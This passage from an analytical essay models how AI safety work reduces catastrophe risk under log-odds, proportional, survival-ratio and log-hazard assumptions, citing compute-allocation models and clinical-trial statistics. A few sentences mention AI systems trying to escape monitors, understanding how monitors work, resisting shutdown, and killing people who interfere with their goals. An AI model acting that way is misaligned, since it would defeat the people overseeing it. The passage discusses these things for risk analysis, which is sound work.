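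| Safety effort | Capability effort | Risk before | Bits from one more unit | Fall in risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 50% | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 9,801 | 99% | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 99 | 99% | 1 | 0.98 |

The first two rows behave as the log-odds model predicts. Safety effort is the same in both, and an extra unit shifts the log-odds by the same number of bits even though the opponent is much stronger in the second. The risk in the last row is also 99%, but because hardly anyone has worked on safety. One more unit there removes almost a hundred times as much risk as in the second row, and about four times as much as at 50%. So a funder who uses Tullock's formula can't work out what a grant achieves from the risk alone. They should expect a lot from the next grant if they think catastrophe is likely because the problem is neglected, but little if they think it is likely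 because the problem is very hard.

Larger values of *m* restore part of the hump. Hirshleifer shows that, if the opponent's effort is fixed, returns to effort increase until the chance of winning reaches (*m* − 1)/(2*m*). When *m* = 3, that chance is one third, so additional safety effort would help most at a risk of two thirds. If *m* is 1 or less, returns diminish from the start.

Hirshleifer also pointed out that a side making no effort is certain to lose under the ratio formula if its opponent makes any, but keeps some chance of winning under the difference formula. He expected the ratio formula to fit battles with full information and no hiding places, and the difference formula to fit messier conflicts. Applied to AI, the ratio formula implies that catastrophe is certain if nobody works on safety, while the difference formula leaves some chance that AI turns out safe anyway. Few people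 would put that chance at exactly zero, which is a point in favour of the difference formula.

The contest formulas do not add independent support for Christiano's argument, though. Jia and colleagues explain one way to derive Hirshleifer's formula. Each side's performance is its effort plus some luck, and the better performance wins, so the rival's performance is the bar. The formula follows if luck has a skewed distribution called the extreme value distribution, because the difference between the two sides' luck is then logistic. If luck is normally distributed, the probit follows instead, and if luck multiplies effort, the ratio formula can follow. Ewerhart and Sun note in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that researchers usually assume luck multiplies effort, but that adding luck to effort may be equally plausible depending on the application.

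### Is AI safety such a contest?

AI safety looks somewhat like a contest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, technical safety research extends the safety range, the level of AI capability that people can handle safely, while other AI research pushes the capability frontier forward. Catastrophe becomes a risk when the frontier passes the safety range, so the risk depends on the gap between them, as in Hirshleifer's formula.

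But the two efforts affect each other. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing damages safety research by leaving less time to study systems at each level of capability and pulling people and AI labour away from safety. Much safety research also consists of evaluating risks, which helps little if nobody can stop a dangerous project. The effects can also run the other way. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), stronger AI systems change how productive a month of safety research is. The same company also often pays for both kinds of research, and its capability researchers aren't trying to make safety fail, as a rival would.

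Among formal models of AI, the closest match is in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), where developers divide their computing power (compute) between safety and performance. A developer's odds of avoiding disaster rise as a power of its safety compute and, in the usual case, fall as a power of its performance compute. The log-odds are therefore linear in the logarithms of the two amounts, much as in Tullock's formula. In one illustration, safety scales with the square root of compute, so quadrupling safety compute with performance unchanged doubles the odds of avoiding disaster, a gain of one bit.

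Jensen and colleagues chose this form because experiments show that the performance of AI models tends to follow a power law in compute. They acknowledge that far less research exists on safety, though results on some safety benchmarks follow a similar pattern. Those results don't show that the odds of avoiding a disaster also follow that pattern, because a model could improve steadily on a benchmark that has little to do with catastrophe.

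Even if the power law holds for each developer, it doesn't give a constant shift in the world's log-odds. In the main version of the model, each developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster, and the world survives only if none does. Suppose there are two developers, each with a 50% chance. The overall odds of disaster are 3 to 1. If one developer halves its own odds, the overall odds fall only to 2 to 1, so a one-bit reduction in that developer's log-odds lowers the overall log-odds by 0.58 bits. The same progress has a smaller effect when the other developer is more dangerous.

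Other recent models do not treat safety as a contestant. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a moratorium using a model in which two states compete and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI companies compete for a prize while sharing the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a log-hazard model, in which safety knowledge multiplies the rate at which catastrophe can strike. Modelers of AI races have evidently not converged on log-odds as the natural scale for safety work.

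### Convenience

Many people learn about log-odds through logistic regression, the standard statistical method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It assumes that each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Because the method is so common, people may think that causes normally work this way.

Most of the reasons for using the log-odds scale are statistical, however. Zorn notes that it simplifies certain calculations, works even when researchers have deliberately sampled more people with the outcome than without it, and gives results that are easy to state as ratios of odds. These are good reasons for an analyst with a large data set, but they aren't evidence of how AI safety research works. Howes quotes the statistician Paul Allison making a similar point, that mathematical convenience doesn't make the logistic curve more realistic than the alternatives. Berkson, who named the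 logit and defended it for years, wrote in 1951 that the logistic function was not necessarily the physical law behind every S-shaped curve.

Zorn also supports the model with the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing assumptions when evidence is lacking. Under this rule, one chooses the distribution that adds the least information beyond what is already known, and for yes-or-no outcomes this can lead to the logistic model. But the result depends on which facts one treats as known. If people know only the mean and variance of research quality, the same rule leads to the normal distribution, which changes the effect at 99% by more than half, as the table of three distributions above shows.

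*In Defense of Logit* (Allison, 2017) offers a better defence, which is that a steady shift in log-odds always leaves the probability between 0 and 1. A model in which every project removes a fixed number of percentage points eventually predicts a probability below zero. Allison gives the example of a similar error, telling a patient that the chance of a hip fracture is 1.05. The fixed-points model therefore can't hold over the whole range, and safety work can't multiply the chance of survival by ten when that chance is already 50%. But log-odds aren't the only way to keep the probability between 0 and 1. The probit, the Cauchy curve and a rule that removes a tenth of whatever risk remains also do so. Allison accepts that the true relationship must be S-shaped but is "not necessarily logistic".

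Allison also expects ratios of odds to stay more stable than differences in probability when the overall risk changes, and illustrates this with a survey of 10,335 Americans. In a linear model, the additional probability of diabetes associated with being black grew from 0.4 percentage points at age 20 to 7.4 points at age 74. In a logistic model, there was no clear evidence that the ratio of odds changed with age. This is the pattern we would expect under the log-odds model, and it comes from real data. However, even for the oldest people in the survey, the risk in Allison's fitted logistic model is below 23%. At low risks, a constant ratio of odds is hard to tell from a constant ratio of probabilities, so the example provides little evidence about which model to trust when the risk is 90% or 99%.

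## What other shapes are plausible, and where does each put the greatest effect?

At least three other models of AI catastrophe give simple rules for what safety work achieves. If catastrophe requires several layers of defence to fail, the same work may remove the same fraction of the risk whatever its level, so it reduces the risk most when catastrophe is nearly certain. If people have to survive several separate threats, removing one of them lowers the total risk most when that risk is low. If danger builds up month by month and safety research slows the build-up, a small project reduces the risk most when the risk is 63%.

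The first and third of these rules give almost the same results as the log-odds model when the risk is small, but all three differ widely when it is 90% or 99%.

### Layers of defence

Engineers use the term **defence in depth** for several protections placed one behind another, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, applied the idea to threats to the whole species. People may prevent a catastrophe from starting, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough that some of them survive and rebuild. Let *c* be the probability that a threat gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past the response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

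*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Halving any one layer's failure rate halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to find the layer whose failure rate they can halve the most times with their budget, regardless of how many percentage points each halving removes.

In the proportional model, work that removes a fraction *f* of the risk lowers the probability of catastrophe, *p*, by *p* × *f*, which grows with *p*. A project that removes a tenth of the risk lowers the probability by one percentage point if it starts at 10% and by 9.9 points if it starts at 99%, so the more pessimistic people are, the more they should value the project.

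The arithmetic is right, but how hard it is to halve a layer's failure rate probably depends on how high that rate is. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, so if the total risk is 99%, every layer fails at least 99% of the time. Halving that failure rate means making an almost useless layer work about half the time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that this may be much harder than halving a smaller probability. In their example, a catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would almost certainly be global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or storing food than on the middle layer, which is meant to keep a catastrophe from becoming global.

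In a variation on their formula, there are three equally good layers, and a project shifts the log-odds of failure in one of them by a fixed amount. The total risk *p* then falls by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *q*), where *q* is that layer's failure rate. The effect is largest at a total risk of 42%, and at 99% it is only 3% of its maximum. So having several layers isn't enough to put the greatest effect near certainty. That result also depends on the assumption that halving a layer's failure rate takes the same effort when the layer hardly works as when it works well.

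A layer that doesn't exist yet fails 100% of the time, and a first attempt at building it might easily work half the time. But the new layer reduces the risk only if it works in the conditions that defeat all the others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide, which is no better than using one technique.

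Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general reasons they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these reasons for failure, though with notable variation. Their analysis was theoretical and didn't measure correlations.

Shared failures are a particular problem for the proportional model when risk is high. For ten independent layers to leave a 90% risk, each would have to fail about 99% of the time. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely may find it more natural to believe that a few conditions defeat every layer at once. If such conditions accounted for 80 of the 90 percentage points, a new layer that halved the rest would reduce the risk by five points, while the proportional model would predict a reduction of 45.

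Unlike an asteroid, an AI could also look for weak points in the layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives, and note that a deliberate attacker can anticipate survival plans and respond to them.

### Threats that must all be avoided

In the survival-ratio model, by contrast, any one of several independent threats is enough to cause catastrophe. The chance of survival is then the product of the chances of surviving each threat.

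Suppose one threat has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe. Removing it raises the chance of survival by a factor of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, whatever the other threats are. If the others leave a 90% chance of survival, the total risk falls from 28% to 10%, a drop of 18 percentage points. If they leave only a 2% chance, it falls from 98.4% to 98%, a drop of 0.4 points. For a small piece of work that raises the chance of survival by a fraction *r*, the gain is (1 − *p*) × *r*, where *p* is the total risk, so the gain shrinks steadily as the risk rises.

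In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether people understand this kind of multiplication. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, aiming to survive all three. Participants sensibly gave more to the projects where money achieved more, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to projects against the disasters that people were least likely to survive.

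One of the paper's examples shows why the threats we are least likely to survive deserve more work. If the chances of surviving two threats are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%). The example also shows that adding up bits across threats can mislead. Going from 4% to 9% gains 1.25 bits and going from 40% to 80% gains 2.58, but the smaller gain raises the chance of surviving both threats more.

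Under the same multiplication, funders should favour the worst threat, yet work appears to achieve little when the total risk is high. These results are compatible because the first compares threats within one world, while the second compares the same work in worlds with different amounts of other danger. If AI is the only large threat, the survival-ratio model gives a pessimist no reason to work on something else instead. The model is discouraging when the work addresses one of several large threats and nobody is addressing the rest.

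When each risk is about 10% or less, the multiplication hardly matters, and adding up the percentage points removed is good enough for most purposes. In a forum discussion of the paper, Elga calculated that if the chances of surviving two threats are 90% and 99%, the same small improvement is worth 10% more on the first than on the second. At 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more.

The survival-ratio model also can't hold at very low risks. A 90% chance of survival can't rise by a factor of 1.25, because the result would exceed 100%. The model makes sense only if the total risk always includes the threat that the work removes, and if pessimists and optimists disagree about the other threats.

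Howes combined the two arrangements in one formula, in which several independent threats must each pass through their own layers. Improving one layer then reduces one threat's chance of causing catastrophe by some fraction. If that chance is 50% and nothing else is dangerous, halving it lowers the total risk from 50% to 25%. If the other threats leave only a 20% chance of survival, the same improvement lowers the total risk from 90% to 85%.

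### Danger that builds up over time

Suppose there are very many small threats and safety research reduces all of them by the same proportion. This leads to the log-hazard model, where each small threat is the risk from one successive day or month of living with dangerous AI.

The **hazard** is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding it up over the dangerous period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of surviving the period is *e*^(−*H*). *Agreements Have a Clock* gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, for a risk of about 11%. Over ten years it adds up to 1.2, but the risk rises only to 70%, because many of the later months would come after a catastrophe had happened.

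The effect of a small project follows in four steps.

1. The chance of survival is 1 − *p* = *e*^(−*H*), so *H* = −ln(1 − *p*).
2. A project that cuts the hazard by a small fraction *s* at every moment lowers *H* by *Hs*.
3. The chance of survival rises by a factor of *e*^(*Hs*), which is very close to 1 + *Hs*.
4. Survival therefore rises by (1 − *p*) × *Hs*, which gives

fall in probability ≈ (1 − *p*) × (−ln(1 − *p*)) × *s*

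The effect is proportional to *He*^(−*H*). Its slope, (1 − *H*)*e*^(−*H*), is zero at *H* = 1, so the effect peaks at a risk of 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2%. It is smaller when the hazard is low because there is little to cut, and when the hazard is high because something else will probably go wrong anyway.

The curve is shifted towards high risk. The effect stays above half its maximum from about 21% to 93% risk, compared with 15% to 85% in the log-odds model. At 99% risk, it is still an eighth of its maximum, compared with a twenty-fifth in the log-odds model.

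Large reductions in the hazard have their greatest effect at a higher starting risk than small ones do, as in the log-odds model. Halving the hazard, for example, raises the chance of survival to its square root. If the risk starts at 99%, survival rises from 1% to 10%. The gain is largest when the risk starts at 75%, where survival rises from 25% to 50%.

How much a better AI safeguard helps depends on how many attempts attackers get. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), developers are combining safeguards at training, deployment and monitoring, but sophisticated attackers still get past them about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time. Halving that rate would lower the chance of a break-in over ten attempts from 50% to 29%. Over a hundred attempts, it would only lower the chance from near certainty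 to 97%.

Economists had used a hazard of this kind before they applied it to AI laboratories. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a formula by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that multiplies a power of consumption by a power of the share of output that society does not give up for safety. Cutting that share by a given proportion therefore cuts the hazard by a fixed factor, however dangerous the economy is. This form is a modeling choice, and for its own calculations the paper replaces it with two more cautious formulas, including one in which the hazard can never exceed a fixed limit.

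### Gan's model of frontier compute

The most detailed recent calculation of this kind for AI is in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026). Gan considers a leading AI company that divides its computing power among capability research (which makes models stronger), safety research (which makes them less dangerous), and serving customers. At "full speed" the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.

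The dangerous period starts with AI that can automate coding, ends with AI that surpasses top human experts, and lasts 18 months at full speed. The company's total compute doubles every six months. Gan divides the danger into state risk, which accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and step risk, which comes from training a stronger one. If *F* is capability and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, then

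hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress in *F*] × *e*^(−*S*)

where *h* gives the state risk and *k* the step risk at each level of capability. The last factor is what makes this a log-hazard model. Adding 0.693 to *S* halves both kinds of danger at every later moment. At full speed, safety researchers take about eight months to learn that much. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from studying the models it already has in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.

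Gan then looks for the allocation that leaves the lowest risk, given limits on how much service customers can lose and a 12-month limit on any delay. In the main example, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months. This is enough to raise safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8%, which lowers the risk of losing control of AI from 75% to 57.7%. For the same loss of service, concentrating safety work early lowers the risk to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger that follows. In this plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% by the middle of the capability scale, while capability research keeps its 50% throughout.

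Gan repeated the calculation for other starting risks. The next table adds what happens to the cumulative hazard and to the odds.

| Risk at full speed | Risk under the policy | Fall, in points | Hazard remaining | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 52% | 1.96 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 | 51% | 1.99 |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 | 51% | 2.09 |
| 60% | 37.6% | 22.4 | 51% | 2.49 |
| 75% | 51.0% | 24.0 | 51% | 2.88 |
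| 90% | 69.4% | 20.6 | 51% | 3.96 |

The policy leaves nearly the same fraction of the hazard at each level of risk, but its effect on the log-odds grows from about one bit at 10% risk to one and a half at 75% and two at 90%. If safety work acts on the hazard, a funder who used the log-odds model to extrapolate a result from low risk to high risk would underestimate the policy's effect at high risk.

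The steady fraction is not evidence that hazard is the right scale. Gan built each case by multiplying the whole hazard by a constant and assumed that a year's pause would cut it by the same proportion each time, so the policy had to leave the same fraction in every case too. The 75% and the judgment that strict regulation would lower it to 40% both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats that judgment as the result of a 12-month pause and derives the productivity of safety research from it. Gan stresses that these are scenario calculations, not estimates of the real probability of catastrophe.

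Another part of Gan's paper is more informative about pessimism, because the risk there rises for specific reasons. Gan examines a policy that gives safety a constant 14.5% of compute. In the main scenario, the policy lowers the risk from 75% to 58%, a 37% cut in cumulative hazard. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the policy lowers the risk from 97.9% at full speed to 96.8%, a cut of less than 12% in the hazard. If the research is productive but much of the knowledge stops applying to stronger models, the risk falls from 87.4% to 77.1%, a 29% cut in the hazard.

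The log-hazard rule therefore works for a pessimist who thinks AI is more dangerous than others believe, but not for one who thinks safety research accomplishes little. The log-odds model has the same weakness.

### The four models side by side

The next table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a small piece of work, meaning a 1% improvement on each model's own scale. These improvements are not equally hard to achieve, so only comparisons within a row are useful.

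| Model | A 1% improvement | 1% risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk | 99% risk | Greatest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Odds of catastrophe fall by 1% | 0.0099 | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.0099 | At 50% |
| Proportional | Risk falls by 1% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Near 100% |
| Survival-ratio | Chance of survival rises by 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | Near 0% |
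| Log-hazard | Hazard falls by 1% | 0.0099 | 0.095 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.046 | At 63% |

At 1% and 10%, the log-odds, proportional and log-hazard rows are almost identical, because halving a small risk is nearly the same as halving its odds or its hazard. Howes similarly notes that when the risk is small, the log-odds are roughly the sum of the logarithms of the layers' failure rates. Halving one of those rates therefore lowers the log-odds by about one bit, compared with 6.7 bits for halving a 99% risk.

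When catastrophe is nearly certain, the log-odds model no longer resembles the proportional model and is almost the same as the survival-ratio model, as with the first digits of the combination lock. The log-odds and log-hazard effects both shrink as the risk approaches 100%, but the log-hazard effect shrinks more slowly. It is 4.7 times the log-odds effect at 99% risk and 6.9 times at 99.9%.

Suppose everyone agrees that a programme would lower a 25% risk to 13.8%, as in Gan's scenario. They could still disagree about its effect at other starting levels of risk.

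| Risk before | Proportional | Log-hazard | Log-odds | Survival-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55% | 0.52% | 0.48% | impossible |
| 25% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 90% | 49.5% | 69.4% | 81.2% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 54.5% | 90.6% | 97.9% | 98.9% |

Someone who starts from 1% ends up at about half a percent on any of the first three models and can safely use the simplest. Someone who starts from 99% might think the programme removes 44, 8, 1 or about 0.14 percentage points, depending on the model. The choice of model matters far more to pessimists, but they have the least evidence for making it, because records of the same intervention at different levels of risk, such as clinical trials, mostly come from fields where the outcome is less extreme.

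### Which safety work fits which picture

Monitoring and containment are the clearest candidates for the proportional model. If a monitor catches half of AI systems' attempts to escape control, and nothing else would have stopped them, it halves the risk of an escape. For that to hold when the risk is 99%, the monitor must still catch half of the attempts in the situations that make people so pessimistic, such as when the AI systems understand how it works. Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, often even over techniques that fail less. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, so that if AI systems begin to resist being shut down, for instance, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely.

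The survival-ratio model is a better fit for work on a single source of danger, such as persuading one reckless developer to stop or preventing the theft of one company's most dangerous model. If that developer was the main problem, the total risk falls a lot. If ten others are equally reckless, the same success barely reduces it. Someone who is pessimistic because many developers are reckless should look for work that applies to all eleven, such as an enforceable rule or a cheap method that every developer would want to use.

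Gan's equation describes work such as a better general method of training safe models, since it makes every later system less dangerous by the same proportion. This holds only if the method keeps working as systems get stronger, other companies adopt it, and it covers the whole dangerous period. In a version of Gan's scenario where danger continues after AI has surpassed the experts, the policy of devoting a constant 14.5% to safety cuts the cumulative hazard by more than 40% but lowers the risk only from 99.98% to 99.25%.

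Slowing capability research doesn't fit any of the four models, because it changes both how long people are exposed and how dangerous each month is. It gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but people also spend more months exposed to existing systems. Gan shows that if safety researchers learn nothing and existing systems are dangerous, moving compute from capability research to safety raises the cumulative hazard. If all the danger comes from training stronger systems and safety researchers are learning something, slowing down reduces the cumulative hazard.

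The log-odds model is most natural for work on a single hard problem that researchers will either solve in time or not, as in Christiano's argument about an unknown threshold. Much technical alignment research may be like that, but it can also improve a monitor or make current models somewhat safer, and those benefits may not follow the log-odds model. A funder who thinks the central problem is almost hopeless could therefore still expect these benefits to reduce risk usefully, if part of the danger comes from systems that they can make safe.

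## What do clinical trials show about treatment effects at different levels of risk?

Nobody can run repeated trials of AI catastrophe, but medical researchers have often tested the same treatment on groups with different baseline risks. Their results count against the idea that a treatment removes the same number of percentage points from every risk. On average, they don't favour the proportional model over the log-odds model, or vice versa. Medicine is more useful for its methods than for these results, because some researchers have used how a treatment works to determine which measure of its effect should stay constant across risk levels.

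### Four measures of the same effect

Let *p*₀ be the risk of a bad outcome without treatment and *p*₁ the risk with it. Statisticians compare the two in several ways.

- The **risk difference** is *p*₁ − *p*₀.
- The **risk ratio** is *p*₁ / *p*₀.
- The **survival ratio** is (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀), where "survival" means escaping the outcome, even if the outcome isn't death.
- The **odds ratio** is the odds of the outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it.

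If the risk difference is the same at every baseline risk, the treatment removes a fixed number of percentage points. A constant risk ratio corresponds to the proportional model, a constant survival ratio to the survival-ratio model, and a constant odds ratio to the log-odds model.

*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these measures with data on drugs for high blood pressure. Treatment lowered the five-year risk of stroke from 1.5% to 0.9% in the lower-risk group and from 20% to 12% in the higher-risk group. The last two columns of the table show the predictions from holding each measure constant, first from the lower-risk group to the higher-risk group, and then from the higher-risk group to a hypothetical baseline risk of 90%.

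| Measure | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Predicted risk with treatment, from 20% | Predicted risk with treatment, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −0.6 points | −8 points | 19.4% | 82% |
| Risk ratio | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12% | 54% |
| Survival ratio | 1.01 | 1.10 | 19.5% | 89% |
| Odds ratio | 0.60 | 0.55 | 13% | 83% |

The true figure for the higher-risk group was 12%, so assuming a constant risk difference or survival ratio gives a very bad prediction. The prediction from a constant odds ratio is off by only one percentage point. The drugs changed the log-odds by 0.75 bits in the lower-risk group and 0.87 bits in the higher-risk group.

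The risk ratio and the odds ratio give predictions only one percentage point apart at a risk of 20%, and data from two groups aren't enough to show which is more accurate. Colnet and colleagues give no confidence intervals because they want only to explain the measures. At a risk of 90%, the two predictions are 29 points apart.

The choice of measure also affects how impressive a treatment seems. The drugs cut the risk of stroke by 40% in both groups, but doctors would have to treat 167 lower-risk patients to prevent one stroke, compared with 13 higher-risk patients. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which physicians' willingness to treat depended on the scale used to report the effect.

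### Counting the living or the dead

The risk ratio is based on the people who have the outcome, and the survival ratio on those who escape it. In 1958 the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps argued that the choice between them should depend on whether the treatment helps or harms. Huitfeldt (2023) explains the argument in *Mindel C. Sheps* with Sheps's example of the polio vaccine. The vaccine can only help people who would otherwise get polio, so the natural measure of its benefit is the share of those people whom it protects.

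*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2022) turned the argument into a causal model in which hidden "switches" determine whether a treatment changes a person's outcome. For example, penicillin might always prevent rheumatic fever in patients infected with one strain of bacteria and do nothing for the others. A constant risk ratio then follows in three steps.

1. Suppose a share *d* of patients have the susceptible strain, and having it is unrelated to a patient's baseline risk. Then a share *d* of the patients who would get rheumatic fever also have it.
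2. Penicillin protects exactly those patients, so the risk falls from *p*₀ to *p*₀(1 − *d*).
3. The risk ratio is therefore 1 − *d*, whatever *p*₀ is.

If *d* were 40%, for instance, the risk would fall from 1.5% to 0.9% in one group and from 20% to 12% in another, as in the stroke data.

The result depends on several assumptions, which Huitfeldt and colleagues call strong. The switch must be equally common in both groups and independent of baseline risk. The treatment must never cause the outcome in someone who would not otherwise have had it, and other kinds of switch must have little effect.

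For treatments that cause harm, the same reasoning favours the survival ratio. Colnet and colleagues use a model based on Russian roulette, in which playing once with one bullet in six chambers multiplies anyone's chance of survival by 5/6. Playing raises a 1% risk of dying to 17.5%, but a 90% risk only to 91.7%, because the bullet makes no difference when the person would have died anyway.

The choice of which ratio to hold constant can greatly change a medical decision. An Israeli study reported that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider a patient whose risk is already 1%. Assuming a constant risk ratio, vaccination would raise that risk to 3.2%. Assuming a constant survival ratio, the same study's result implies a risk of about 1.0027%, an increase roughly 800 times smaller. They think the second figure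 is much more realistic, since the vaccine probably triggers myocarditis in a few susceptible people rather than tripling each patient's existing risk.

A treatment that helps can also have a constant survival ratio. This could happen if one strain of bacteria always caused the illness unless the patient took a specific drug, and patients could also get the illness in other ways. Giving everyone the drug would then be like removing one of several independent threats. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this mechanism biologically implausible for most drugs, because it would make the patient's own immune system irrelevant.

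Others had reasoned this way before Sheps. According to Huitfeldt, the entomologist W. S. Abbott proposed an equivalent formula for insect sprays in 1925, and C. I. Bliss, who originated the probit model, extended it in 1939. Huitfeldt takes the repeated rediscovery of the idea as a sign of its appeal, but it is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold for any particular treatment.

### A mechanism for the odds ratio

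A constant odds ratio can also come from a different mechanism, in which treatment shifts patients' scores and a cut-off determines who counts as ill. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, explains in its handbook how to combine trials that report average depression scores with trials that report only how many patients were depressed. The method assumes that scores follow a logistic distribution and that treatment shifts them without changing their spread. Under those assumptions, a shift of one standard deviation changes the log-odds of being above the cut-off by 1.814 natural units, or about 2.6 bits, wherever the cut-off is.

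This is Christiano's threshold argument with depression scores in place of research quality. Both versions assume a logistic distribution, but in medicine researchers can test that assumption by measuring the scores.

Huitfeldt and colleagues show that their switches can't justify a constant odds ratio. Two groups with different baseline risks can have the same share of responsive people and still have different odds ratios. To guarantee equal odds ratios, researchers would in practice have to match the groups on every cause of the outcome, which would make every other measure equal too. The proof uses the fact that a mixed population's odds ratio is not a simple average of its subgroups' odds ratios. Huitfeldt and colleagues warn against drawing overly general conclusions from this proof.

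This result assumes that responsiveness is independent of baseline risk, so it does not apply to the threshold mechanism. Under that mechanism, a patient responds only if their score would otherwise have been just over the cut-off, and the share of such patients depends on where the cut-off lies. A treatment that halves the odds protects about half of the people who would otherwise have the outcome when the baseline risk is 1%, a third when it is 50%, and about one in a hundred when it is 99%.

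So the log-odds model and the proportional model differ on a factual matter: how the share of otherwise bad outcomes that the work can prevent changes as the risk rises. Under the proportional model that share stays the same, while under the log-odds model it shrinks because most cases are then far from the threshold.

### Is the odds ratio "portable"?

Some medical statisticians argue that the odds ratio should be the default everywhere. In Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, the main objection to the risk ratio is that it depends on how common the outcome is, so researchers can't apply a risk ratio from one population to another. The odds ratio is supposed to measure only the strength of the effect.

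They treat an exposure such as smoking like a diagnostic test. In a hypothetical example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it, which gives an odds ratio of 2.42. If these percentages stay the same while the share of people with lung cancer rises from 10% to 90%, the odds ratio stays at 2.42, but the risk ratio falls from 2.24 to 1.11.

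But the two percentages need not stay fixed. If smoking gave cancer to a constant share of the people who would otherwise have escaped it, smokers would make up a smaller share of cancer patients as other causes of cancer became more common. Assuming that both percentages stay fixed guarantees a constant odds ratio from the start. The attempt to base the log-odds model on Bayes' rule has a similar problem.

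Doi and colleagues also analysed 140,620 trials from 14,960 **meta-analyses**, studies that combine the results of several trials on one question. They found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. But they pooled the trials without grouping them by meta-analysis, so they were largely comparing different treatments for different illnesses. This result doesn't show that any single treatment has the same odds ratio in low-risk and high-risk patients.

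After critics objected, Doi and colleagues defended their position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, recommending that researchers use odds ratios throughout and convert them to risks only for interpretation. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) replied in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* that the reasoning was circular. They examined how odds ratios and risk ratios varied with baseline risk in 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses and found that the pattern differed from one setting to another. In some meta-analyses, the risk ratio was portable and the odds ratio was not. They concluded that neither is universally portable and that researchers should report how an effect changes with baseline risk.

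The dispute continues in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which repeats the argument that a common odds ratio can hold across very different baselines but a common risk ratio can't, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2019), in *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta-analysis*, give an example of this problem in which the baseline risk is 30% and a treatment typically multiplies it by about 2.7, with wide variation between studies. The standard statistical model would then give a risk above 100% in over 40% of studies.

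The limit matters much less for work that reduces risk. A risk ratio below one always gives a valid probability, so the proportional model could hold at every baseline risk.

Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, identifies the more general mistake in the theoretical reasons some researchers give for expecting ratios to vary less than risk differences. Wang argues that these reasons show only that a ratio's possible values don't depend on another quantity, such as the baseline risk. Any odds ratio is possible at any baseline risk, but the actual odds ratio may still differ between baselines.

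### Comparisons across many treatments

*An empirical study of the effect of the control rate* (Schmid, 1998) tested 115 meta-analyses for a linear relationship between a treatment's effect and the risk in the untreated group (the baseline risk). The risk difference varied significantly with baseline risk in 31% of them, compared with 13% for the risk ratio and 14% for the odds ratio. About 5% would show a significant relationship by chance.

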